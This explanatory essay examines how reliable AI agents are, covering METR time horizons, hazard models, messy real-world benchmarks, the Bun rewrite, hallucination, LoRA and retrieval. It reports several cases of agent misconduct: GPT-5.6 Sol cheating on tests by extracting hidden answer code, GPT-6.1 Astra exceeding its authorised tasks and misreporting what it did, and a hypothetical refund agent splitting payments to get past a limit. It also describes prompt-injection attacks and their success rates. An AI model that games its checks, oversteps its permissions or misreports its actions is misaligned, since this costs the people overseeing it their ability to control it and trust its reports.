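Most jobs don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each in current tests. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success rate to the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on this curve is 50%.

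A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, which serves only as a measure of difficulty. It does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish much sooner than people do.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Because these gains came over a succession of models, they give some support to the view that steady improvement will be enough.

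Growth has been faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models on it. METR (2026) notes that the new estimates mostly fall within the old margins of error. On the new set, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and developers can't expand it as quickly.

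### The half-life model

METR's main figure is the horizon for 50% success, which is too low for most work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out horizons for higher success rates. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in the time a human would take. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% horizon.

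This is the *pⁿ* model with minutes in place of steps. If an agent's success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, it is 25% on two-hour tasks, because the agent must get through two such hours. The horizon at success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

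Ord also worked out how long reliable performance would lag behind 50% success. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) takes about two more years. If they double every four months, the first lag would be about two years and each further nine would take about 13 months. On these assumptions, agents become reliable at any fixed task without a new idea, but well after they first start to succeed at it.

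Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. In the table, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are the ones Ord used, and the others are METR's.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

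The gap between the predicted and measured 80% horizons is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well within the noise. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon was less than a third of the predicted one, and Claude Mythos Preview's was at most about three fifths.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then 111 minutes. To reach 80% overall, it also has to succeed at a good share of the harder tasks, which it can do only if they are very short. Its 80% horizon is therefore 21 minutes, or 0.19 of the 50% horizon, even though the hazard is constant throughout each task.

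METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on task length.

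A horizon mainly reflects differences between tasks, and it is little help in predicting what happens when an agent repeats one. An agent with an 80% horizon of three hours probably succeeds nearly every time at most three-hour tasks and fails nearly every time at a few, rather than failing at each of them one time in five. If so, a company can limit the agent to the jobs it can do, unless every job is new.

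*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on four out of four attempts. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard were constant, and no shorter if agents always succeeded or always failed at a given task.

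### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Another possible reason is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent might be most likely to fail at the start, for instance by misunderstanding the request, and become safer once it is on the right track. People seem to have something like this advantage. In METR's data they had a success rate of about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard it would have been under 1% by then. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the rate each time the length doubles, while his model requires squaring it.)

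In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ) and *λ* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Agents had a *k* of about 0.6 and people about 0.37. The *k* for agents barely changed as models improved, so progress had come from a lower hazard throughout the task.

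This makes a large difference at high success rates. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds instead of four minutes. The 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by about ten doublings instead of six. Ord adds that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody really knows what these horizons are.

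Zhao argues that the Weibull result doesn't show that the hazard falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce exactly the same curve. So can a mixture of tasks on which the hazard rises. With METR's type of curve, the hazard could still be constant on every task whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. By that rule, we can't tell from the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview whether the hazard changes.

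Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes over the course of a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an otherwise similar two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task is harder, because the second hour is riskier than the first. Zhao made this comparison using METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the original dataset, the results favoured a rising hazard.

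That finding is fragile. In the newer dataset, it held for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test by comparing runs from different batches. When he used only tasks that people had timed, it disappeared for all ten leading models. It also depends on the assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The numbers would look the same if longer tasks were harder throughout. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, which is roughly what Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

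### The limits of the tests

Time horizons also have problems as a measure of progress. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Adding more would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

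METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons. That is plausible, but METR hasn't measured the level of reliability that matters most for unsupervised work.

The doublings do not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that nearly all tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also had to rely on estimates of human time for 29% of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

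Some newer models exploit flaws in the tests. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

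In November 2026 METR updated its time horizon plot and released a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

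METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically, and agents do worse on the messier ones. The human times come from people who are new to the work, so an experienced employee might need much less than 16 hours for a "16-hour" task. Horizons on a company's own work could therefore be much shorter. OpenAI's update *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This would put their 50% horizon on such work at roughly three hours or a little less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on real research has grown far more slowly since June than extrapolations from METR's plot predicted.

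OpenAI's figures also fit the idea that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty. Its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that took four to eight hours. If the chance of failure per hour were constant and all tasks were equally hard, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to 21%. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

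## What happens to agents in messy real-world settings?

The tasks behind METR's time horizons are mostly tidy. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues checked all but their shortest tasks for 16 features that make real work harder, and gave each task one point for every feature it had. The features fall roughly into four groups.

- *Goals and checks.* The task comes from real work that nobody has simplified. A program can't fully score the result, the instructions don't fully explain the scoring, and the result has to serve an unstated purpose as well as meet the stated conditions. The agent has no ready way to check its answer.
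- *Surroundings.* Conditions change even if the agent does nothing. It is hard to tell what caused what, opponents exploit weak play, or the agent has to coordinate several things in real time.
- *Mistakes.* The agent has a limited supply of something it needs, such as guesses. It can't easily return to the starting point, or an early mistake can do permanent harm.
- *Demands on the agent.* It must find out things it could not have known in advance, cope with an unusual constraint, build or change its own tools, or improve its own general abilities.

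The definitions are fairly exact. For instance, a task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a below-average professional would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work.

METR's tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The refund case would score about 5, because it is real work, a payment is hard to undo, an early mistake can lose the money for good, and the agent has to ask which order the customer means and can't easily check whether the payment went through. So even a routine office task can be messier than the average task in the best-known measure of progress.

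Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8% relative to what task length would predict. If that held beyond the range of the data, a task with nine points would lose about half of its expected success. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

Agents improved no more slowly on messier tasks than on tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This counts against the claim that agents need an architectural leap, because if present methods couldn't handle messiness, success rates on the messier tasks should have levelled off. But even METR's messier tasks lacked some of the difficulties of real-world work. None involved working with other autonomous agents, and few punished a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues also defined messiness by features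 that they expected to give the models of that time trouble, so it could well affect later models differently.

Messiness that slows people down doesn't always hurt agents. In one experiment, researchers gave the files in a search task meaningless names and removed the name of the report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the question gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

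Agents also struggle when they lack background knowledge, which the 16 features don't measure directly. METR gave agents real repair jobs from its own software. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. The code's maintainers did it in less than five minutes, an outside contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. The models knew the programming tools well but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

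### Hidden and changing information

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents tended to assume they already knew how to do a task. The agents would guess how a tool worked, even when told that a manual was available, and open the manual only after an error. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer, found a similar weakness in much stronger models.

One of its 108 tasks is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use an outdated company website, read the right amount from untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and find employee details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a simulated user. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task.

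The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 stopped improving at about 13%, though it used less than a fifth as many tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on an earlier version of the test. Part of this drop is due to task length rather than messiness, because the median task on the original OSWorld took people only about two minutes. But length can't explain all of it, since agents often failed at tasks that people found easy.

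Yuan and colleagues found that agents lost track of stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. These were bigger problems than clicking the right buttons or writing code. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. They did worst when they had to work out and remember something that no screen showed directly, such as which of two conflicting records was still valid.

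Yuan and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on larger models or longer runs than on agents that can keep track of a whole task and catch their own mistakes. This somewhat supports the view that agents lack something, but it doesn't show whether a new kind of model or better software would supply it.

Partial scores on this test are easy to mistake for completion rates. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent can earn partial credit for those it passes. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, so the tasks it didn't complete were about 43% done on average. OpenAI later reported 72.6%, which is also a partial score and should be compared with the 54.8%, not the 20.6%. An agent with that score could have fully completed anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them. The difference matters for an expense claim, since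 one with 26 correct details and the wrong amount may be worse than no claim.

Even two partial scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on the 82 tasks that work offline in an August release, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) covers all 108 tasks in a June release. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* could also run typed commands, whereas the main official results typically come from agents that could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard.

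### Work that only a person can judge

An agent can have all the information it needs and still fail because nobody has given it a way to tell good work from bad. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, most of them paid jobs, in fields such as product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

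The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder gave an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is consistent with a rise from six projects to 38. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

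This is fast progress from a very low base, and 15.8% probably understates how close agents are to human freelancers, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first either and the realistic maximum is therefore below 100%. But the index leaves out much of what makes freelance work messy. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists direct contact with clients and long-term evaluation among the exclusions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the projects are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions.

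Agents fail at most of these projects even though they have a clear brief, the right files and no interruptions. Part of the reason may be that they are weaker at video, audio and 3D design than at text and code. Another reason may be that they can't tell whether a client would accept a design, so they can't use that judgement to improve their own drafts. Mazeika and colleagues found that current automated systems could not judge the work. They had also tried detailed scoring lists, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

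The same difficulty is greater in research, because even the goal is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

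Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. But unlike most comparisons between tidy and messy work, this study had the same agents do both parts of the same projects. The agents had the technical skill to run the experiments, so poor coding can't explain why they failed.

### Dealing with people for weeks

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase of the test. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. According to Anthropic, it claimed for a time to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Most tests don't include people who look for an agent's weaknesses and exploit them,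 as these employees did.

In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with newer ones and gave Claudius a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that weeks with negative margins became rare but the agents still had serious trouble working on their own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

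The change from losses to mostly profitable weeks is a real improvement, and it happened without a new architecture. But the model and the organisation changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A shop can also be profitable despite large losses on some sales. If it makes $2 on each of 20 sales and loses $30 on the next, it is still $10 ahead. An agent can therefore be good enough to run a snack shop long before it is reliable on every sale, but that level of reliability wouldn't be enough for an agent that handles medical records.

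### How often people step in

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed systems, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Deployed agents typically took only a few steps before a person intervened. Teams made them reliable through the design of the whole system rather than advances in algorithms.

This shows that engineering can make agents dependable enough to use, at least in small jobs under supervision. Few of these companies had tried long jobs without supervision, so the study doesn't show whether engineering would be enough for those. The study also dates from the end of 2025, and its interviews cover only teams that reached deployment.

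Even developers with the newest models often have to step in. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In October, the agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks of that length. If more than half of those successes also needed intervention, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks alone.

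The help may have been as small as answering a question, and a good human assistant would ask questions too. Who notices the problem matters to a manager because the person can do other work if the agent stops and asks when it needs help. If the person has to watch for mistakes, the agent saves much less time.

### Staying within authorised limits

An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task isn't reliable, even if the result is correct. Suppose the shop's refund agent may pay out up to $50 and a customer is owed $80. The agent could get around the limit by splitting the refund into two payments. A test that checked only the total in the database would count this as a success. An agent that oversteps its limits may even get a higher success rate than one that stops to ask.

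In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

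Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. This makes sense because an obstacle looks much the same to an agent whether it is a fault to work around or a limit to respect.

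The case is evidence against the simplest steady-improvement view, that every part of reliability rises with capability. The model got better at completing tasks but worse at staying within limits and reporting honestly. But it is a single model, and the published accounts don't include how often it overstepped. OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the regression while it continues to refine the model, which suggests it expects to fix the problem without starting over.

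The inaccurate reports may be the more serious problem for a company that uses agents. Staff can often undo the damage when an agent oversteps and says so, but if its account is wrong, they have to check everything it did, including the work that was fine.

### Why some very large jobs succeed

One job contrasts with all this, and it was far larger than most of those above. Bun is a popular program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, mostly to get rid of crashes caused by memory-handling errors. According to the account quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite it.

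In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, but hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. The model read or wrote nearly 80 billion tokens, most of them repeated input that costs little, and the work would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

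Sumner spent about three hours preparing with Claude before any coding began. Willison describes trial runs, many coordinated agents, and "adversarial review", in which some agents look for faults in the work of others. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he had unlimited access to the model and an interest in the result. People are also more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned. But a program in daily use is strong evidence that agents can do very long jobs of this kind.

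The rewrite had three advantages. The goal was clear, because the new program had to do what the old one did. Developers could check the result automatically, by running tests or by giving both versions the same input and comparing the outputs. Mistakes did little harm, because the old version kept working until the new one was ready and the team could throw away any bad code. The table rates the other cases on these three conditions, using rough judgements.

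| Work | Clear goal | Automatic checks | Mistakes easy to undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun rewrite | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use since June 2026 |
| Engineering in the two research projects | Yes | Mostly | Yes | All completed |
| Research questions in the same projects | No | No | Yes | No substantial progress |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | No | Yes | 15.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Partly | No | Partly | 20.6% |
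| Project Vend | Yes | Slow (profit) | No | Losses, then mostly profitable weeks |

Claude Fable 5 completed the Bun rewrite, which would have taken a team a year, but failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which typically take a person less than two days. Both kinds of work had a clear goal and allowed second attempts, but only the rewrite could be checked by a program. This suggests that automatic checks matter more than the length of the task. They let a system try again until the work passes, so a high error rate adds time and expense but doesn't spoil the result.

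This is a single, uncontrolled comparison. The rewrite also had an expert in charge and a huge computing budget, and it consisted entirely of code, these models' strongest area. In the two research projects, the goal and the checks became unclear together, so we can't tell which of these problems did the harm.

A single job can also include both parts that a program can check and parts that it can't. When an agent issues a refund, a program can check whether the refund is within the time limit and whether the amount matches the order, but not whether the agent chose the order the customer meant. The customer may discover the mistake only when the wrong item disappears from her purchase history.

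## Did the earlier breakthroughs make AI systems more reliable?

The argument for a leap assumes that each of the five earlier breakthroughs removed a stubborn limit. That argument would be much stronger if unreliability had been one of those limits. Researchers have rarely repeated the same tasks on models with and without a given breakthrough. The Princeton comparison of reasoning models with other models is an exception, so pass^k can't settle the question for the other four breakthroughs.

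The next best measure is how often a system hallucinates, or makes plausible but false statements, such as citing a court case that never happened. Hallucinations matter for agents because agents act on what they write. A refund agent that invents an order number, or reports a payment that never went through, does more harm than one that stops and asks for help.

### Large language models

Before large language models, developers usually trained a separate model for each task. A shop that wanted to sort its customers' messages would label thousands of them as refunds, exchanges or complaints and train a small model on them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that replaced this, in which developers first trained a transformer on general text and then fine-tuned it for a task. This worked significantly better than training on the task's data alone, and larger transformers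 generally did better still. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, could adapt to a task from just a few examples in its prompt, although the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

Scale and pretraining removed the need for a large training set for every task, but they also brought a kind of failure that small models didn't have. A small model that sorts messages can choose the wrong label, but it can't make up a refund policy as a language model can.

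Next-token prediction makes some false statements almost unavoidable. Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "Her birthday is" for someone whose birthday never appeared in its training text. Its best prediction gives each day a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities are accurate, but the system still has to pick a date. That date will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and nothing in the finished sentence will show that it was a guess.

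*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mathematically derives a minimum rate of hallucination for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. The result applies to the first stage of training, and later stages can lower the rate, so the theorem doesn't show that finished products have to hallucinate. Lowering the rate this way does make the model's probabilities less accurate.

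Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem persists through those later stages because of how most tests are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. Guessing would then score better than declining only when *p* was above 50%. They want the field to change how its main tests are scored, and they think adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main ones still reward guessing.

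Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, published a test that does penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only partially.

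When the test came out in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, which Artificial Analysis tentatively attributed to the model's size. But Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. GPT-5's rate was more than three times as high. Making models larger seems to have given them more knowledge without making them better at declining to answer when they don't know the answer.

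Even among the newest models, one that knows more can still be worse at declining to answer when it doesn't know. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. A company that can look up whatever the model doesn't know would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

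Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%. This isn't strictly comparable with the 28% of a year earlier, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Still, a fall of that size suggests that developers can greatly reduce confident errors once they set out to.

### LoRA

LoRA reduced the storage needed for fine-tuned models. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so every fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up as much space as the original, about 350 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues suspected that the adjustment was much simpler than the model, and that the product of two small matrices could represent it.

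Let *W*₀ be one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA replaces it with

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is far smaller than *d* or *k*. Training leaves *W*₀ alone and adjusts only *A* and *B*. Since *B* starts out as all zeros, the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

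Each attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. With a rank of 4, *A* and *B* together have 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 weights. Hu and colleagues trained one such pair for each of two matrices in each of the model's 96 layers. That makes 192 × 98,304, or about 18.9 million weights, roughly 0.01% of the full 175 billion. These fit in a file of about 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Training also needs less than a third of the memory. Afterwards, developers can add *BA* to *W*₀, so the customised model runs as fast as the original.

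LoRA lost almost no quality compared with full fine-tuning. On a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 reached 73.8% accuracy with full fine-tuning, and 73.4% and 74.0% with two sizes of LoRA. Results typically varied by half a point between training runs. Even LoRA with a rank of 1 did nearly as well.

Those results are from 2021. The AI company Thinking Machines revisited the comparison in 2025 with newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Its *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of this stage of training, provided developers apply it to all the network's layers. Hu and colleagues had applied it only to attention. LoRA falls behind when the dataset holds more information than the small matrices can store. It also takes less computation. For a matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns, full fine-tuning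 takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token, while LoRA takes 2*N*² + 6*Nr*, which is just over two thirds as many when *r* is much smaller than *N*.

LoRA mainly reduced the computing resources needed to fine-tune large models. This let many more people fine-tune them, but it didn't produce better models than full fine-tuning would have.

These experiments don't show whether narrow fine-tuning makes agents more consistent, because they measured average accuracy, prediction error or reward, not whether repeated attempts at a task agree. There is indirect reason to think it should help. If fine-tuning on refunds raised an agent's chance of success from 80% to 95% on every refund, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 0.81. A fine-tuned model may also depend less on the exact wording of its prompt. But any such gain would come from fine-tuning, which developers could already do before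 LoRA, at a higher cost.

Fine-tuning could also make an agent less robust to change. If the shop trains its agent on thousands of past refunds, all decided under the 30-day rule, and then cuts the limit to 14 days, that training makes the agent more likely to apply the old rule, even if someone updates the instructions. LoRA reduces the computing power needed to retrain the agent, but someone first has to notice that it needs retraining.

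### Retrieval-augmented generation

RAG, which researchers at Facebook introduced under that name in 2020, gives a model access to facts newer than its training and to private documents such as a shop's order records. The system splits documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. It inserts these into the prompt, and the model generates an answer from them. A shop can therefore update the information its agent uses by replacing a document.

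Some companies presented retrieval-augmented generation as a cure for hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) cites the legal technology company Casetext, which spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, and the publisher LexisNexis, which promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, registering their plan in advance so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

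Retrieval made the legal tools hallucinate less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, but they were still far from dependable. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have had a 2% to 16% chance of getting no hallucinations.

The refund case shows how a system can retrieve documents and still get the answer wrong. If the collection holds the shop's old policy but not the website with the new 14-day limit, the agent will quote the wrong rule. If it includes both, the search may rank the old policy first, because both cover the same subject and similarity of meaning doesn't show which is in force. And if the search returns both, the model still has to work out which one applies.

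The legal study is out of date, since both the tools and the models behind them have changed. More recent figures come mostly from developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, compares GPT-5's reasoning version with the older o3 on prompts like those that ChatGPT users send. With web browsing on, GPT-5 gave 78% fewer responses containing a major factual error. The exact figure is uncertain because an AI model did the grading, and it agreed with human checkers on only 75% of the claims they both judged. On two public sets of open-ended factual prompts, GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 both with and without browsing, so much of the improvement must have come from better training rather than retrieval.

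Invented material is still enough of a worry in legal work that Artificial Analysis's current test of legal agents gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Retrieval also adds parts that can fail. When OpenAI tested models that had to use a browsing tool that was switched off or returned errors, o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, for instance by making up the information it should have looked up. GPT-5 did so 11% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in which the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

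Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone plants text for the agent to find, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. A model that never reads outside material isn't exposed to this. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 such attacks against OpenAI's models. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 27.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. That is a big improvement in one generation, but an agent that reads thousands of customers' emails gives attackers many more than 15 attempts.

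### Natively multimodal models

Early systems that handled images usually joined two separate models. An image encoder turned an image into numbers, and a small connecting layer converted these into a form that a language model, trained only on text, could process. A natively multimodal model instead learns from the start how words relate to what appears in a picture.

Multimodal models helped make agents less dependent on text. If a customer with two recent orders sends a photo of the item that arrived, a multimodal agent can compare it with both orders and may not need to ask which one she means. It can also work from screenshots, so in principle it can use any program that a person can. A text-only agent needs a written description of every window and button, which many programs don't supply.

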